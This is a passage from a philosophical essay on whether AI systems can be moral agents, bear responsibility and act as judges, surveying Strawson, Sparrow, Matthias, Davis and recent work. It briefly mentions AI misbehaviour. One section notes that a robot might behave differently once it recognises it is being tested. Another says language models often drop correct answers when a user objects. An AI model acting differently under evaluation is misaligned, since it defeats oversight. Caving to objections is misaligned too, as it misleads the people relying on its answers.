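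Véliz could say that a person who has had a headache knows first-hand what it is for something to be bad *for someone* and can apply that idea to harms they have never suffered, whereas a robot has only read that such things are bad. This is a reasonable account of where our idea of harm comes from, but it leaves open whether a being that acquired the idea in another way, and used it just as well, would understand too little to be a moral agent.

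### Motivation and "true" moral agency

One objection is that Semler's robot might know what is right but have no motive to do it. She replies that people do not always act morally in order to feel good. Most philosophers reject the theory that everyone ultimately pursues their own pleasure, and followers of Immanuel Kant hold that respect for the moral law should move us whatever we feel. If desires need not involve feelings, a robot could also want other people's lives to go well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, because it would not enjoy satisfying them.

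This answers the charge that an unfeeling agent would have to be selfish or inert, but it is less effective against Véliz's complaint that the robot would not *care*. Semler concedes that the robot would not imagine how others feel and be moved by it. In her sense, caring amounts to wanting others to do well and acting on it. Many people will feel that this description leaves something out, but it is difficult to say what the missing part would do.

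The other objection is that Semler has diluted moral agency, much as critics say Floridi and Sanders did. Unlike them, Semler keeps responsibility in the definition. An opponent could say that only *conscious* intentional actions count. But people do many things without conscious attention, and a driver who runs someone over while steering out of habit isn't excused by that. The opponent could instead count the intentional actions of any being that is conscious in general, which would include the driver's. This position is consistent, but it restates the requirement that moral agents be conscious without giving a reason for it.

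Semler admits that people will resist her conclusion if their theory of responsibility gives a central place to emotions such as resentment and guilt. For them, her argument may show only that reasoning about morality is not enough.

### Zombies and corporations

Semler and Véliz both appeal to zombies but reach opposite conclusions. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no reason to deny that it is responsible merely because it doesn't know what being harmed feels like.

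The description already assumes much of what is in dispute. A zombie behaves like us by definition, so it will say that it did wrong, but Véliz would say that it only produces the words and doesn't know this. The example cannot settle the dispute for either side, but it does narrow it. Since the zombie does everything that we do, Véliz cannot say that it would overlook a victim or give a worse explanation. She has to hold that experience matters to moral agency even when it makes no difference to conduct.

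We also can't learn much from the example about what engineers can build, because a zombie, unlike a language model, has a brain exactly like ours. Perhaps human-level moral competence depends in practice on abilities that bring consciousness with them. Semler herself expects the capacities to be hard to build without consciousness playing the role it plays in human morality.

Corporations seem to be a better example of moral agents without consciousness, because they are real. Many philosophers hold that a company can be a moral agent and can be to blame for, say, polluting a river, although it has no conscious experience. If they are right, a moral agent need not itself be conscious.

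But a company consists of conscious people. When a board decides whether to close a leaking plant, its members can imagine drinking the water. Someone who thinks moral agents must be conscious can therefore say that the company's moral understanding comes from its members. Semler accepts that critics can make this reply, and she doesn't rest her argument on corporations. The example of corporations supports the claim that an agent as a whole can lack experience, which would matter for a court in which people and machines decided cases together. It gives almost no support to the claim that a machine deciding alone could be a moral agent.

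### The dispute in 2026

Recent work has moved from what robots feel towards what they can commit themselves to. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens are persons because they have two "moral powers". One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which includes acting *from* fair principles, not merely in accordance with them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires conscious experience, so a robot that had both would be a person with claims on the rest of us, even if it felt nothing.

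Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that acting from a principle differs from merely conforming to it if the commitment would survive a change of circumstances, whether or not the agent has an inner feeling of commitment. They point out that Rawls wanted to exclude citizens who keep the rules only while it suits them. Researchers could test a robot's commitment by checking whether it supported the same fair procedure in the minority as in the majority. They could run many such tests on a robot and very few on a person, though a robot that recognised a test might behave differently in it.

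Acting from principle may require more than reliability, though. One proposed mechanism is a component that monitors a robot and blocks any action that would break the rules. If a supervisor intercepts every dishonest letter a clerk writes, only honest letters go out, but we wouldn't call the clerk honest. To act from principle, whatever makes the robot's decisions would itself have to be committed to the rules.

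In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) distinguishes two kinds of consciousness. One is simply having experiences, as a cat presumably does when it hears a tin opener and expects food. The other is reflective self-consciousness, the ability to make up one's own mind, stand by a judgement, and revise it on learning that it was wrong. The cat cannot ask whether the sound is good evidence that food is coming. Rousse thinks moral agency depends on reflective self-consciousness, although in humans that ability depends on having experiences.

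This gives engineers something more definite to look for. A robot would have to keep track of what it has asserted, notice when new evidence conflicts with it, care about getting the answer right, and change its view because it was mistaken. Rousse argues that current language models fail to do this, partly because they often drop a correct answer as soon as a user objects. A model that writes "I was mistaken" may be giving a suitable reply without withdrawing a belief. A court could check whether a robot judge abandons sound rulings too easily by having the landlord's lawyer object to one without offering a new argument.

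Rousse thinks that a robot that met these conditions without having experiences would be a moral agent that nobody could wrong, and that our moral categories have no place for such an agent. It might be morally dependable, but it would have nothing at stake in being right. Others doubt that such an agent is possible. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* points out that on some plausible views autonomy itself entails phenomenal consciousness, and that philosophers have neglected this connection.

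There is more agreement about existing systems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current AI has the two moral powers. Semler (2025) goes further in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, arguing that existing systems lack mental states altogether and so do not act intentionally. This conflicts with List's more generous approach to language-model agents, but the disagreement is about beliefs and goals, not experience.

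### What each answer would mean for a judge

If Floridi and Sanders are right, courts could have robot judges that are moral agents almost immediately, but the tenant would gain very little. She could say the machine had done evil when it broke the threshold, but she would still have to look for a person who was responsible.

If Himma and Véliz are right, an unconscious machine could never treat the person it judges rightly or wrongly, however good its rulings were. Véliz also worries that calling the machine a moral agent would let the people who built and chose it escape blame. A court also could not establish that a machine was a moral agent by testing its behaviour, because a zombie, which behaves like a conscious being but experiences nothing, would pass every such test. The court would need evidence of consciousness, and there is no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine.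 But these objections would rule out robot judges only if a judge must be a moral agent.

If Semler is right, the court can decide whether the machine is a moral agent by examining its concepts, reasons and understanding, without considering whether it is conscious. The court may still have grounds to prefer a human judge. Semler argues that anyone who objects to an unconscious robot judge passing sentence must explain what conscious experience contributes to the sentencing decision.

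Semler's thesis discusses two cases. In one, Mel asks a mechanic to move her up the queue so that she can get home to her sick cat. A robot mechanic would be acceptable if it were a moral agent and weighed her request fairly against the other customers' claims. In the other, a commander decides whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her. Semler thinks it matters that this commander is human, because the decision is part of a relationship that a being without feelings or interests could not fully share. The tenant's request for two more days is much like Mel's. Semler considers jury service one of the harder cases to assess.

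## Can a robot be held responsible, and who answers if it cannot?

A tenant who loses her home because of a bad ruling may want not only her home back but also for the judge to admit the mistake, explain it, or suffer for it. She could demand the same of a robot judge, but a robot may not be a suitable target for such demands. If it isn't, she needs to know whether anyone else is.

### Strawson on resentment

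Much of the modern debate about responsibility begins with feelings like hers. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson compares two people who tread on someone's hand, one by accident while trying to help, the other out of contempt. The pain may be the same, but the victim will resent the second person in a way she doesn't resent the first. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes. They respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us, and they rest on a demand that others treat us with some regard. We feel indignation when we make that demand on a stranger's behalf, and we may feel guilt when we make it of ourselves.

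Strawson describes two ways resentment can be misplaced. Sometimes the person has an excuse. If a judge refused the tenant's extension because a clerk had lost the hospital's letter, the tenant has no reason to resent her for the ruling, but the judge still owes litigants proper attention. In other cases, such as that of a very young child, we cannot reasonably demand any regard from the person. Philosophers call this an exemption. We then take an "objective attitude", thinking about how to manage, treat or train the person. Strawson says we can talk and even negotiate with such a person, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

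Most people would probably take the objective attitude to a faulty robot judge and want the court to switch it off and find out what went wrong. But Strawson denies that we exempt anyone because determinism is true. We exempt the child because she cannot yet take part in ordinary adult relationships. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks resentment of robots is misplaced has to show more than that a robot runs on a program. They have to show that robots cannot take part in relationships in which people make demands of one another and respond to them.

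The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry about this approach: if responsibility is only a matter of how a community responds, a town could make its robot judge responsible by getting used to resenting it. R. Jay Wallace accepts that responsibility depends on our practices, but argues that a commitment to fairness is central to them, so we can still ask whether it is fair to hold a particular agent to a demand. The worry is practical for machines that companies design to seem human. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) warns that if social treatment settled moral status, a company could obtain that status for its product by spending enough on advertising.

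### Character, judgement and regard

Gary Watson distinguished two senses in which someone can be responsible. An act is attributable to an agent if it reveals what she values. She is accountable for it if others may demand better of her and respond adversely when she falls short. Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) added answerability as a third sense. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility from the Margins* describes a theory in which attributability concerns the agent's character, answerability her judgement, and accountability her regard for others. An agent may therefore be responsible in one sense but not in another. Angela Smith's 2012 reply, which has the same main title as Shoemaker's paper, defends a unified account of responsibility.

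The division allows a partial answer for robots. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, uses contemporary accounts of responsibility to show how we might hold artificial systems responsible. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, reads Tigard as suggesting that a system with even one of the relevant features could count as responsible in that respect.

Attributability is probably the easiest kind of responsibility for a robot to have. If a court's model refuses extensions to sick tenants month after month, however their lawyers word the request, "the model is harsh" explains its rulings better than "the model made an error". A company may have trained it to be harsh, but the harshness can still be part of the model's character, just as cruelty can be part of a person's character even if it came from a cruel upbringing. The case for attributing harshness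 to the model is weaker if giving it a different name makes it lenient.

Answerability is harder. A language model can tell the tenant why it refused the extension and can respond when she objects. But to be answerable, it must also have made the judgement it gives as its reason.

Accountability is the hardest kind of responsibility for a robot to bear. On Michael McKenna's theory, blame is part of a conversation in which someone acts badly, the victim blames her, and she gives an account of herself, perhaps by apologising. Gogoshin cites Coleen Macnamara's view that the target of blame must be able to feel guilty and express that guilt by making amends. A robot judge could withdraw its ruling, write an apology and pay compensation from a fund. But if it has no experiences, it cannot feel guilty, and the tenant may be unable to forgive a performance of guilt. Gogoshin calls this the danger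 of a "blame vacuum".

### Punishing a machine

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that machines cannot be responsible in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and looks for someone to hold responsible for the war crime:

1. An army may fight only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes.
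2. The programmers are not responsible for a choice the weapon made by itself, provided that they had warned the army of this risk.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible either, because the more autonomous the weapon is, the less he controls what it does.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because a responsible agent must be one that we can punish, and we cannot punish something that cannot suffer.
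5. So nobody is responsible, and the army should not use such weapons.

The fourth step makes two assumptions that are open to question. One is that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment. Gogoshin draws on Angela Smith's distinction between being blameworthy and being someone others should actively blame. On this view, a robot might be responsible even if punishing it would never make sense.

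The other assumption is that punishment requires suffering. Tigard notes that we fine corporations, even though it is implausible that they could respond as a guilty person should. But a fine at least costs the shareholders money, and a manager may lose her job. A fine on a robot judge would only take money from the budget of the court that ran it.

Some philosophers think punishment is purely a way to influence future behaviour. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask whose motives we should try to change. On that view, engineers could punish a robot by retraining it. Floridi and Sanders propose penalising artificial agents that misbehave by monitoring and modifying them, confining them to a disconnected part of cyberspace, or deleting them. Schmitz and Bryson object that these are ordinary cybersecurity methods, and that using them no more holds an agent responsible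 than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

Schmitz and Bryson also have their own argument against punishing machines, which doesn't depend on whether machines can suffer. The threat of punishment works on people because they cannot switch off their aversion to losing liberty, money or rank. Engineers could give a robot an aversion to penalties, but its operator or a hacker could remove it almost instantly, along with any memory of earlier penalties. This is a better argument for a court to consider than Sparrow's, because it would apply even to a robot that felt pain. It shows that a court shouldn't rely on threats to keep a robot judge honest, but it doesn't settle whether the robot has done wrong.

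### The responsibility gap and the retribution gap

Three years before Sparrow, Andreas Matthias had described what he called the responsibility gap. He was concerned with machines that learn:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns from experience may come to follow rules that nobody wrote and nobody can predict.
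3. So its makers and operators are not responsible for what it does when it follows those rules.
4. The machine is not responsible either, so nobody is.

John Danaher identified another gap in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), which concerns what people want after a harm:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it.
2. As robots do more of our work, they will cause more of the harm.
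3. Robots do not deserve to suffer for it, and often their makers and users do not either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it.
4. So people will often want retribution when there is nobody who deserves it.

The law can require someone to pay compensation without closing Danaher's gap. In a 1983 case that Tigard cites, an American jury awarded $10 million to the family of a man killed by a robot, but the award did not identify anyone who had meant to harm him.

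People may then punish someone merely because she is within reach, the kind of scapegoating Danaher feared. One likely victim is a human overseer who takes the blame for a system she could not really control. Schmitz and Bryson mention Madeleine Elish's term for such a person, the "moral crumple zone". In a court this might be the official who clicks "approve" on each of the machine's rulings.

There is some evidence that people want to punish machines. Gabriel Lima and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people in two studies for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). Participants wanted to punish automated agents that had done harm, even though they did not attribute mental states to them. They also doubted that the punishment would deter anyone or satisfy the demand for retribution, and they were unwilling to give the agents property that a court could take away.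 The cases were hypothetical, so these reactions may not predict how a real victim would feel. But they support Danaher's claim that the wish to punish persists when people can see no suitable target. They also suggest that wanting to punish a robot is weak evidence that it deserves punishment, since participants wanted to punish agents to which they attributed no ill will.

### Is anyone always answerable?

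Many philosophers deny that the gaps are this wide. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard argues that the problem shrinks once we recognise several kinds of responsibility. Perhaps nobody at the court service deserves blame for a particular bad ruling, but its director can still explain why she installed the machine, what tests it passed and why she kept using it after the first complaints. Deborah Johnson adds that whether there is a gap depends on human choices. In the 1990s, Helen Nissenbaum suggested that the law should set an explicit standard of care for software and make producers strictly liable, so that they would have to pay for harm even when they were not at fault.

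Matthias's first step is also too strong. Engineers can predict that a robot judge will treat some tenants unfairly, and testing can give them an idea of how many, even though they cannot predict which ones. Similarly, a man who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even though he did not know whom it would bite, because he knew that it might bite. Matthias's argument works only for kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected, and after years of experience with language models there are fewer of these than in 2004.

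Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that someone should agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. Behdadi and Munthe object that the responsibility gap remains if nobody agrees, and that if responsibility depends on what people deserve, a volunteer cannot remove it from a wrongdoer by taking it on. A minister who says she takes responsibility for a robot judge's rulings can accept a duty to compensate tenants and to resign if things go badly, but she does not become guilty of the rulings.

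Perhaps we should also tolerate some gaps. Gogoshin sets the retribution gap aside because the desire for revenge is morally suspect and civilised societies already discourage acting on it. Danaher went further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). Some decisions involve a serious moral loss whichever option we choose, and making them weighs heavily on people, so he thinks it can be good to hand some of them to machines. A judge who must evict a sick tenant might welcome the relief, but the tenant might object that a judge's dread of such decisions is a good reason to look for an alternative to eviction.

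### Gogoshin's rule-abiding robots

Gogoshin makes the most direct case for counting robots as responsible and begins, as Strawson did, with how we actually hold people responsible. In Gogoshin's example, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents him, which is unpleasant and gives the man a reason to keep his promises. But the unpleasantness isn't what made breaking the promise wrong, and he could learn to keep promises merely to avoid it. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame directly shape only behaviour, and that in this way we are "programming one another".

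We also rarely learn why people behave well. If a colleague is helpful, we don't usually ask whether she cares about us or wants to impress the boss. Gogoshin therefore thinks that our standard for responsible agency, in practice, is the ability to behave reliably as moral norms require. A robot that could do this would meet the standard and belong to the moral community. It would lack moral autonomy, the ability to be moved directly by moral reasons, but Gogoshin suspects that many people lack this too.

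Strawson's example of the trodden hand is a problem for this argument. Two people tread on the victim's hand in the same way, but she responds differently to them because she believes one of them despises her. Gogoshin can reply that she is inferring his motives from his behaviour and may be wrong. But misjudging motives sometimes is different from ignoring them. Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency. That would seem to excuse a career fraudster while holding a usually honest man responsible for a single lie.

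The more practical part of the proposal survives these objections. Gogoshin recommends "alternative accountability structures", institutions that take responsibility when a wrongdoer cannot. They would help the wrongdoer make amends, or make them for him, and give the victim somewhere to go for help. Gogoshin mainly has in mind people who struggle to answer for their actions because of addiction, poverty or mental disorder, but the same institutions could deal with harm caused by robots. A tenant might take her complaint to an office with the power to reopen her case, explain what happened and compensate her, whether or not the robot was a moral agent. Gogoshin thinks this can work only if society first reaches a legitimate consensus about which roles robots should have.

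### From the machine to the institution

Behdadi and Munthe want philosophers to ask how far machines should take part in moral practices, instead of whether they are moral agents. They mention that machines could share responsibility with the people they work with. They also compare very advanced machines to children, whom we give more responsibility as they grow up. How much responsibility to give a machine would depend on the value of its task, the harm it might do and the wider social effects of including it.

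The proposal leads to what Behdadi and Munthe call a demarcation problem. Any rule strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and a rule loose enough to include all those people may let in machines that do not belong. For example, a court that required its judges to feel guilt about mistakes might have to dismiss some competent human judges. If it required only consistent rulings with written reasons, a language model might qualify.

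Schmitz and Bryson avoid the problem by assigning responsibility only to people. They write about public bureaucracies, such as tax and benefits offices, and use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have mistaken a machine for a moral agent. For example, if a benefits office tells a claimant that "the system decided", and everyone accepts this, nobody is held responsible for the decision. Schmitz and Bryson argue that this happens because of how people design the software and the office that uses it, and that AI does not make it inevitable.

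Their explanation draws on Max Weber's account of bureaucracy. Officials give up some of their freedom to act on their own convictions. In return they get secure careers, and little or no blame as long as they follow the rules. The arrangement works because officials care about their jobs and because each of them answers to someone else, in a chain that ends with elected politicians. AI can extend what the officials are able to do, as muscles and ligaments do for a body, but it cannot be a link in the chain. Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for using it:

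- The office must keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects.
- People must be able to verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
- The AI must not undermine the office's ability to carry out the law faithfully or to provide long-term stability.

The last condition is a reason not to use one model everywhere. Schmitz and Bryson follow Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public services are stable partly because officials have different moral outlooks and correct one another. Some question bad instructions, and a few become whistle-blowers.

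Schmitz and Bryson say that the people who answer for a decision need real discretion as well as something to lose. The official who merely clicks "approve" has something to lose but no discretion, so putting her name on the ruling would not satisfy the first condition.

The framework fits courts less well than it fits tax offices. Judges do not take instructions from elected politicians, so a chain of command cannot make them accountable in the same way. A robot judge's decisions are also harder to check. Schmitz and Bryson describe a system that highlights where two documents disagree. A person can check the result by reading the documents, without understanding how the system works. An official could similarly check whether a robot judge had read the dates in the hospital's letter correctly. But to check whether it was right to refuse the extension, she would have to weigh the tenant's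 illness against the landlord's interests herself, which is most of the work of deciding the case. If the court gives her three minutes for each file, she has time to confirm the dates but not to weigh those interests, so she cannot honestly answer for the refusal.

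## Does deciding a case require moral judgment?

Reading the date on a hospital letter is a factual task, but weighing a tenant's illness against her landlord's interests seems to involve values too. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, argues that this difference may set a limit on robot judges. Davis, an American law professor, assumes that machines will eventually surpass people at every factual task in law, including predicting rulings and writing persuasive arguments. But he follows David Hume in doubting that anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is". If machines cannot make value judgements at all, more intelligence won't help, just as multiplying zero by a bigger number still gives zero. His argument has three premises:

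1. Judges must sometimes make moral judgements.
2. Making a moral judgement requires a first-person perspective, the point of view of someone who has experiences and makes choices.
3. Machines cannot have a first-person perspective.

It follows that machines cannot do everything judges do. Davis calls this only the beginnings of an argument, and some of its premises are weaker than others.

### Where morality enters the law

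Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether we can say what the law *is* without judging what it *ought* to be. Natural lawyers such as Ronald Dworkin think we cannot, at least in some cases. Dworkin held that interpreting the law requires judging both how well an interpretation matches existing statutes and rulings ("fit") and how morally attractive it makes the law ("justification").

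Suppose a statute lets courts extend a deadline for "good reason", and past rulings leave it unclear whether an illness must have made filing impossible or only very difficult. A machine might soon be better than any lawyer at checking which reading fits the rulings, but it would also have to judge which reading is fairer. Davis points out that these two questions are nested, so a court could not easily give the question of fit to a machine and leave the question of fairness to a human. Before a judge can assess fit, she has to decide how much weight to give the statute's wording, history and purpose, and that decision is partly moral.

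Legal positivists think that the content of the law ultimately depends only on social facts, such as what the legislature enacted. Inclusive positivists, such as H. L. A. Hart, add that these facts can direct judges to consult morality. The US Constitution, for example, bans cruel and unusual punishments. On this view, social facts determine whether judges must ask if a punishment really is cruel or only what people thought cruel when the ban was adopted. Exclusive positivists, such as Joseph Raz and Scott Shapiro, deny that morality ever helps determine what the law is.

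Exclusive positivism looks like the best theory for a robot judge, but its defenders accept that judges do more than state the law. Raz compares morality to foreign law. A British court may have to apply Polish law to a dispute, but this doesn't make Polish law part of British law. Judges may likewise have to apply moral standards that are not part of the law. Shapiro accepts that a judge may need moral judgment to decide whether a contract is unconscionable (grossly unfair).

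Rules can also leave a case unsettled. Hart distinguished a rule's "core" of settled cases from its "penumbra", where judges must look to social purposes to decide. He denied that these purposes have to be moral, since a wicked legal system could pursue wicked ones. Davis replies that a machine unable to weigh good aims would probably be no better at weighing evil ones.

All three schools can therefore accept the first premise, which is only that judges sometimes need moral judgement. In *Algorithms and adjudication*, Lucy (2023) considers hard cases in the appeal courts of common-law countries, where this need is clearest, and argues that using algorithms to decide them would replace adjudication, not improve it. That may be true of appeals, but many courts spend much of their time on clearly easy cases.

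A positivist could also say that a robot judge's rulings would be valid law if the legislature had authorised them. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, replies that this objection concerns validity in the abstract and leaves open whether the people governed by the rulings would regard them as legitimate. The objection also leaves open whether the machine would decide well.

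### How much moral judgement does each task need?

Since the first premise holds only for some judicial work, it matters which work a court wants to hand over.

| Task | What the decision-maker does | Moral judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a benefit | Puts income and family size into a formula | None, once the facts are clear |
| Applying a deadline | Counts the days | None, unless someone asks for an exception |
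| Extending time for the tenant | Decides whether her illness excuses the delay and whether an extension is fair to the landlord | Some, on a narrow question |
| Sentencing | Weighs the harm, the offender's blame and the offender's circumstances | A great deal, unless the law fixes the sentence |
| Deciding whether a punishment is unconstitutionally cruel | Interprets a moral word in a legal text | Disputed: a natural lawyer will say a great deal, while some positivists will look only at historical practice |

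Lawmakers can change how much moral judgement a task needs. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) discusses the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which took away most of US federal judges' discretion over sentences. The resulting sentencing grid was so mechanical that officials wrote a simple computer program to apply it. Some liberal legislators had supported the Act because they hoped fixed rules would prevent biased sentences.

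The people who designed the grid still had to make moral judgements about how much punishment each crime deserved, but they made them in advance, for offenders they would never meet. A legislature could do the same for late defences by giving seven extra days to anyone who was in hospital. A machine could then apply the rule without moral judgement, but the rule would also cover people who were in hospital for planned cosmetic surgery. Many lawyers value discretion because it lets a judge correct a rule that covers too much.

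### Predicting what a good judge would decide

A machine might avoid the need for moral judgment by predicting how human judges would rule. Davis (2018) argues in *Law Without Mind* that this is a second-best approximation.

Suppose a model trained on thousands of rulings estimates that 70% of judges would refuse the tenant's extension. Choosing to follow the majority is itself a moral decision, and a bad one if most judges share a prejudice against tenants. Past rulings reflect caution, habit and bias as well as moral judgement. To copy only the moral judgement, the model would have to distinguish it from the rest, which seems to require the capacity for moral judgement that prediction was supposed to replace.

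The data would also go out of date if robot judges replaced all human judges, because circumstances would change and there would be no new human rulings to learn from. A court could reduce this problem by giving a random sample of cases to human judges, though it would need to keep enough human judges in regular practice to do the work well.

Davis admits that we don't know whether people make better moral judgements than machines would. His objections are strongest against systems that only predict. A language model can generate an argument that the common ruling is wrong, and its developers can tell it to disregard prejudice, though they would still have to decide what counts as prejudice.

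Prediction is more useful to a lawyer than to a judge. A landlord who wants to know whether he will probably win needs only a forecast. A judge who asks what the law requires her to do is looking for moral guidance, and Davis thinks she usually cannot find it without making moral judgements of her own. He calls this view "legal dualism" because it holds that positivism is the best account of law when we want to describe or predict it, and natural law is the best account when we want law to guide us.

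### Does moral judgement need a first-person perspective?

Davis offers two main reasons for his second premise. If moral claims only express preferences, someone must have those preferences. If moral claims can be true or false, physics or chemistry probably couldn't detect their truth, so it takes a subject with a point of view to recognise it. He adds that this wouldn't make morality a matter of opinion, because there might be right answers that only beings with a point of view could find.

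He also points to how engineers built "moral" machines in 2019. They could give a machine general principles, examples of right and wrong actions, or both, along with a method for resolving conflicts between them. In each case people supplied the morality, and they would have to step in again when circumstances changed or their instructions turned out to be wrong.

This evidence is weaker now that Kutasov and colleagues have found that training a model to give advice on ethical dilemmas also improved its own conduct in quite different situations. People still supplied the model's underlying values, but human judges also learn their values from others, so the test is whether the learner can judge new cases well and correct its teachers' mistakes.

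The second premise also depends on what "first-person perspective" means. It could mean having experiences or having a standpoint, a set of aims and commitments from which to evaluate things. Davis's reasons support the need for a standpoint, but they don't show that a standpoint must involve experience, and Semler denies that it must. If only a standpoint is necessary, the third premise becomes much harder to defend, because Davis would have to show that machines cannot have aims and commitments, not just that they are not conscious.

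*Do Judges Need to Be Human?* (Sourdin and Cornes, 2018) describes a responsive judge as one who acts with intuition, empathy and compassion as well as conscious legal reasoning. This is an attractive picture of a good judge, but it rules out machines only if a judge must feel compassion rather than just act as a compassionate person would.

A later version of Davis's argument relies less on consciousness. Davis (2022), in *Of Robolawyers and Robojudges*, predicts that AI will get better at working out how to achieve goals, but not at forming them. He would therefore welcome robot lawyers, whose clients set their goals, and resist robot judges.

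An example from his 2018 article shows why it is risky to give a machine a goal that merely sounds sensible. A self-driving car is told to save as many lives as possible. A drunk driver swerves towards it while a child is crossing the road. If the car acts to protect the child, the driver has a 5% chance of surviving and the child 55%, so an average of 0.6 people survive. If it protects the driver, he has a 95% chance and the child 5%, an average of 1.0. The car therefore protects the driver, although he caused the danger. Similarly, a court's machine told to minimise successful appeals might favour landlords, who can more easily afford to appeal.

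The example shows that somebody must choose the goals carefully and notice when they lead to a bad result, but it doesn't rule out a machine doing this. Human judges don't choose all their own goals either, since the legislature sets many of them.

### Consciousness, free will and the unified self

Davis supports the third premise by observing that science seems able to explain everything a computer does but has not explained the first-person perspective. He therefore doubts that computers have this perspective, and he discusses three aspects of it.

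The first is consciousness. Daniel Dennett and others have suggested that it is a kind of illusion. Davis finds this self-defeating, because an illusion needs someone to experience it. He also discusses John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following an English rulebook for matching symbols. The answers would fool a native speaker, but the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that a computer could likewise produce the right words without understanding them. Davis notes that Searle denies only that *simulating* consciousness is enough to make a computer conscious, not that a computer could ever be conscious.

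Davis's treatment of free will starts from how it feels to make a decision. A judge deciding whether to grant an extension assumes that she could rule either way and that her own reasoning will determine her ruling. Even if she believes that free will is an illusion, that belief doesn't help her decide the case, so she still has to think about what to do.

The unified self raises a similar puzzle. Davis imagines a machine that copies a person so exactly that nobody, including the two people who walk out, can tell which is the original. Neither seems to have a better scientific claim to be the same person as before. It is also hard to say, in purely scientific terms, what makes anyone the same person from one minute to the next. Yet it is hard to plan our lives without assuming that we will still be the same people tomorrow.

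These are real puzzles about people, who have a first-person perspective even though science has not explained how brains produce it. The lack of an explanation therefore cannot show that computers have no such perspective. Davis concedes that we have no account of what it would take for a computer to have experiences, and Avery mentions the possibility that AI is already conscious and we haven't realised it. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about robot judges, but it falls well short of showing that they are impossible.

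Several replies to the usual conditions for moral agency also apply to robot judges. If List is right that free will exists at the level of agents, its absence from a robot's hardware does not rule it out, just as its absence from individual neurons does not rule it out in people. If Dennett is right, machines may lack nothing important that people have. Avery answers that people at least live inside the illusion, treating reasons as their own and accepting blame, while AI systems do not claim to do so. But a chatbot will readily write that it accepts blame for a mistake, so a system's claims about itself cannot settle the matter. As for the self, courts could run hundreds of identical copies of a robot judge, and it would be odd to ask which was the original. But it is not clear why a copy would need an answer to that question in order to rule on a late defence.

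### Does a judge need free will to judge well?

Davis acknowledges in a footnote that a machine might be able to make moral judgements and still not be a moral agent, because it lacked free will or consciousness. This separates two questions that people often confuse: what a judge needs to decide cases well, and what she needs to deserve praise or blame for her decisions.

Judging well doesn't require the kind of freedom that Galen Strawson and Sam Harris deny. Even if Strawson is right that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, a judge who reads the hospital's letter and thinks carefully about what it shows would still give fairer rulings than one who throws it away. Harris, whom Davis discusses at length, agrees that deliberation matters because it changes what we do.

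Deciding a case does require the ability to respond to reasons, which many compatibilists count as free will. A judge who compulsively refused every late filing would be a bad judge because the hospital's letter could not affect her ruling. We can say this without deciding whether she is to blame.

Dworkin thought that anyone who makes a decision must take responsibility for it, at least in her own mind. Perhaps a judge cannot deliberate unless she treats the choice as hers. But she might think that way while deciding without being free. A robot that compared the two possible rulings and adopted one as its own judgement might be thinking in much the same way.

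A judge may need to do more than respond to reasons to deserve praise or blame. For example, she may need a history that did not leave someone else in control of her values. A court that only wants better rulings can ignore these further conditions and test how its judges respond to reasons. But the conditions matter if the court also wants someone to be blameworthy for a bad ruling, unless it can fairly blame a person who chose or supervised a robot judge.

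### Seeing a wrong for the first time

A judge might weigh every reason put to her and still fail to see that someone is being wronged. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that much of morality lies in learning to see other people justly. Van Grunsven draws on Murdoch and uses "moral perception" to mean our ability to see others as people who matter and who have thoughts and feelings. We do this easily with most people we meet, but often fail with those who are disabled, old or from a group that others look down on. We can get better at it, as when the parent of an autistic child gradually learns to see meaning in gestures that once seemed to have none.

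Van Grunsven argues that one purpose of modern law is to support this kind of progress. The ban on judicial torture reflected a new view of what a human body is owed, and civil rights and disability laws brought more people into public life, where others had to deal with them as equals. Judges contribute when they meet the people in a case and see something the legal categories leave out.

Automation could halt this progress, because a system trained on past rulings tends to repeat them. Human judges mature, and new generations replace them. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, whom van Grunsven cites, call this "value-updating" and point out that it happens without anyone planning it. Fully automated courts would lack this process. People who suffered an injustice might also stop bringing it to court if they thought no argument could change the outcome.

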